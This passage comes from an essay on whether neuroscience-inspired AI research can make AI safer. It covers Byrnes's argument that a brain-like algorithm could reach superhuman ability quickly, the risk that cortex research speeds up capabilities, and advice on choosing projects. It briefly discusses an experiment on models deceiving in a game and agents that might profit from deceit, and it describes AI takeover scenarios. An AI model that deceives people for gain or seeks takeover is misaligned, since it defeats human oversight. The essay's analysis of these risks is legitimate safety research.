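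The experiment took little computing and, unlike most of the vision work, directly measured a behaviour that matters for safety. But the test was narrow. The tuning may have taught the models to answer for the other character as they would for themselves, which in this game gives the true answer. An owner may not always want a model to tell a burglar where the valuables are. Nobody knows whether the effect would persist in an agent that could gain from deceit over a long task.

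### Byrnes's bet on a different kind of AI

Byrnes answers the charge of irrelevance differently, because he thinks language models are the wrong thing to prepare for. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that a far more powerful kind of AI has yet to be discovered, and that the human brain proves it can exist.

Byrnes describes the cortex as a roughly uniform learning algorithm built from about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people used this same design, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, but nobody has turned any of them into a program with the cortex's abilities.

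He guesses that such an AI could be trained to human level, and run, on a single consumer graphics card. He also thinks that going from the first version that looks impressive to one that outperforms people at almost everything would take 30 person-years of research or less, compared with millions in the *AI 2027* scenario. If he is right, researchers would have little time to study the new system before it became dangerous. They would need to have worked out its reward function in advance, which is the reason to study human social drives now.

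Companies would pay a lot for this algorithm, so why has nobody found it? Byrnes replies that valuable ideas sometimes take a long time to appear, as wheels on suitcases did, and that the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof doesn't refute Byrnes's point, since the problem did stay open for 167 years, but it does weaken his claim that language models will be no more than a useful tool in the search for the new algorithm, as search engines and programming libraries have been. A model that can help settle the Riemann hypothesis might also help work out how the cortex learns. Byrnes says he wouldn't much mind being wrong about this, because his concern is what happens after the discovery.

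Others expect the dangerous systems to develop from language models. *My research agenda and work* argues that developers will probably add systems for continuous learning, planning and self-control to language models, and that the result will be the first AI able to take over. It acknowledges that Byrnes's kind of AI could be built first.

The evidence since 2025 has mostly gone against Byrnes's expectation that language models would soon stall. In December 2025 he joked in *My AGI safety research* that they would plateau "any day now". In June 2026 he added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) saying that he regretted the word "plateau". He points out that chess programs get better every year and will never take over the world, and that language models might likewise keep improving at some things but always lack other abilities that matter more.

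This version is more careful but harder to test. The models could improve on every benchmark without contradicting it, and Byrnes doesn't share his reasons for expecting the gap because he fears they would help someone build the algorithm. His one concrete marker is an AI founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

His position also supports only part of NeuroAI. If he is right, robust image classifiers and tuning today's language models on brain scans are irrelevant. The relevant work is studying the hypothalamus and brainstem and turning the findings into reward functions.

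### Could this research speed up AI instead?

If, as Byrnes argues, understanding the cortex would let anyone with a graphics card build a superhuman AI, then researchers who reverse-engineer the cortex are doing the most dangerous work there is. Byrnes writes that he desperately hopes they keep failing, at least until there is a better plan for making such an AI safe. He also says that people looking for something more powerful than language models tend to describe their work in words that sound like safety, such as "robustness", "controllability" and "interpretability", and he thinks they are sincere but mistaken. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* he asks researchers not to publish insights that bring powerful AI closer, and their managers not to base pay and promotion on open publication.

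The goals of improving AI and making it safer overlap in NeuroAI. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2024), Anthony Zador discussed how development and evolution might teach AI to learn from less data, how electrical spikes might save energy, and how animals balance many objectives, which he calls alignment. The first two would make AI cheaper and stronger, and only the third is about safety. IARPA funded MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) to improve machine learning, and the project's data now appear in research that the roadmap presents as a route to safer AI.

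So far the effect on capabilities seems small. MICrONS began in 2016 and published its main results in 2025. In the meantime, companies built modern language models without it. Neither training vision networks on recordings nor brain-tuning speech models has been a shortcut to stronger AI.

Two objections, that neuroscience is too slow to make AI safer and that it will speed AI up, can both be right only if capability needs less from neuroscience than safety does. That may be so, because one insight into how the cortex learns could be enough to build on, whereas a safe set of motives needs many parts to be right at once. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) reports a citation analysis that found a real and strengthening connection between the fields, so ideas from one can reach the other.

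A rough way to sort projects is to ask whether a company would pay for the result. If a finding would cut the cost of training, companies have good reason to look for it themselves, and a safety-minded neuroscientist would mostly speed up the search. Byrnes doubts that profit will ever push companies to do the most important alignment research in time. By this test, work on social drives, or on whether neurons resist adversarial images, looks better than work on how the cortex learns so much from so little data. The test is imperfect, because a drive that makes an agent care about a goal for longer would also make the agent more persistent, which companies may want.

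### Choosing this work

A neuroscientist thinking of moving into this field should first consider how soon she expects powerful AI. If she expects it before 2030, she should favour projects that use existing recordings and finish within a year, such as testing whether brain data do anything that captions can't. She might also study AI models directly, since recording from every unit in a network is much easier than recording from a brain. If she expects it in the 2040s, a five-year project on the hypothalamus becomes reasonable, and so does building instruments.

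She should also expect the neuroscience to be the easier part. Byrnes spent 2024 on how social instincts might work in the brain and 2025 trying to turn the results into a way of aligning AI, which he found much harder. He explains that many existing experiments can disprove a theory in neuroscience, but almost none can disprove a theory of how to align a brain-like AI, because no such AI exists. He has also published part of his list of open neuroscience questions for others to take up, which would be a practical place to start.

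Her choice of skills matters too. The Transmitter's *Rethinking neuroscience graduate education in the age of AI* (2026) asked six neuroscientists what students should still learn, what they can drop and what universities should add. For safety work, the vision experiments suggest adding training in strong adversarial attacks, because a neuroscientist who can run them would catch mistakes that her colleagues miss.

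Finally, she should ask how useful her project would be if it did nothing for AI. A better recording method, or an account of why mice stop attacking pups, would help medicine whatever happens with language models, unlike a slightly more robust ResNet-18.
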